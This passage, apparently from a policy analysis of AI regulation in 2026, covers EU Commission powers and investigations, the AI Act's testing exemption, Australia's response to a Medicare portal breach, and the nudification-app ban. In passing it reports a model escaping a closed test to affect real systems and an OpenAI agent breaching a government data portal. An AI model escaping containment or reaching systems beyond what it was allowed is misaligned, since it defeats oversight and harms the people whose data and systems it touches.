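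Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. This response could do the most to change who judges AI systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It does not depend on the companies for its funding or its staff's careers, although it needs their cooperation to understand the models. The EU adopted the law that created these powers in 2024, so this independent check existed before the incidents that are now testing it.

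However, the law may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. If the exemption does apply, the Commission will have independence and authority but no jurisdiction over the stage at which these failures occurred.

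**Australia.** An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In November, the government was considering stricter rules. Condemning the breach does not change who judges OpenAI's systems. The three-month delay is a strong argument for a duty to tell the government promptly, which would improve its access to information, but an independent inspector would be a larger change.

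**The EU ban on "nudification" apps.** These apps use AI to make fake nude pictures of people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* announced that the ban took effect in December 2026. The ban prohibits a product because of what it does, and doesn't change how other AI systems are judged. A ban is probably the right remedy, since the harm is obvious without an auditor.

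The same set of amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties require companies to assess a system's risks before they sell it, which could reveal harms that the people affected would never notice, but most companies will carry out the assessment themselves.
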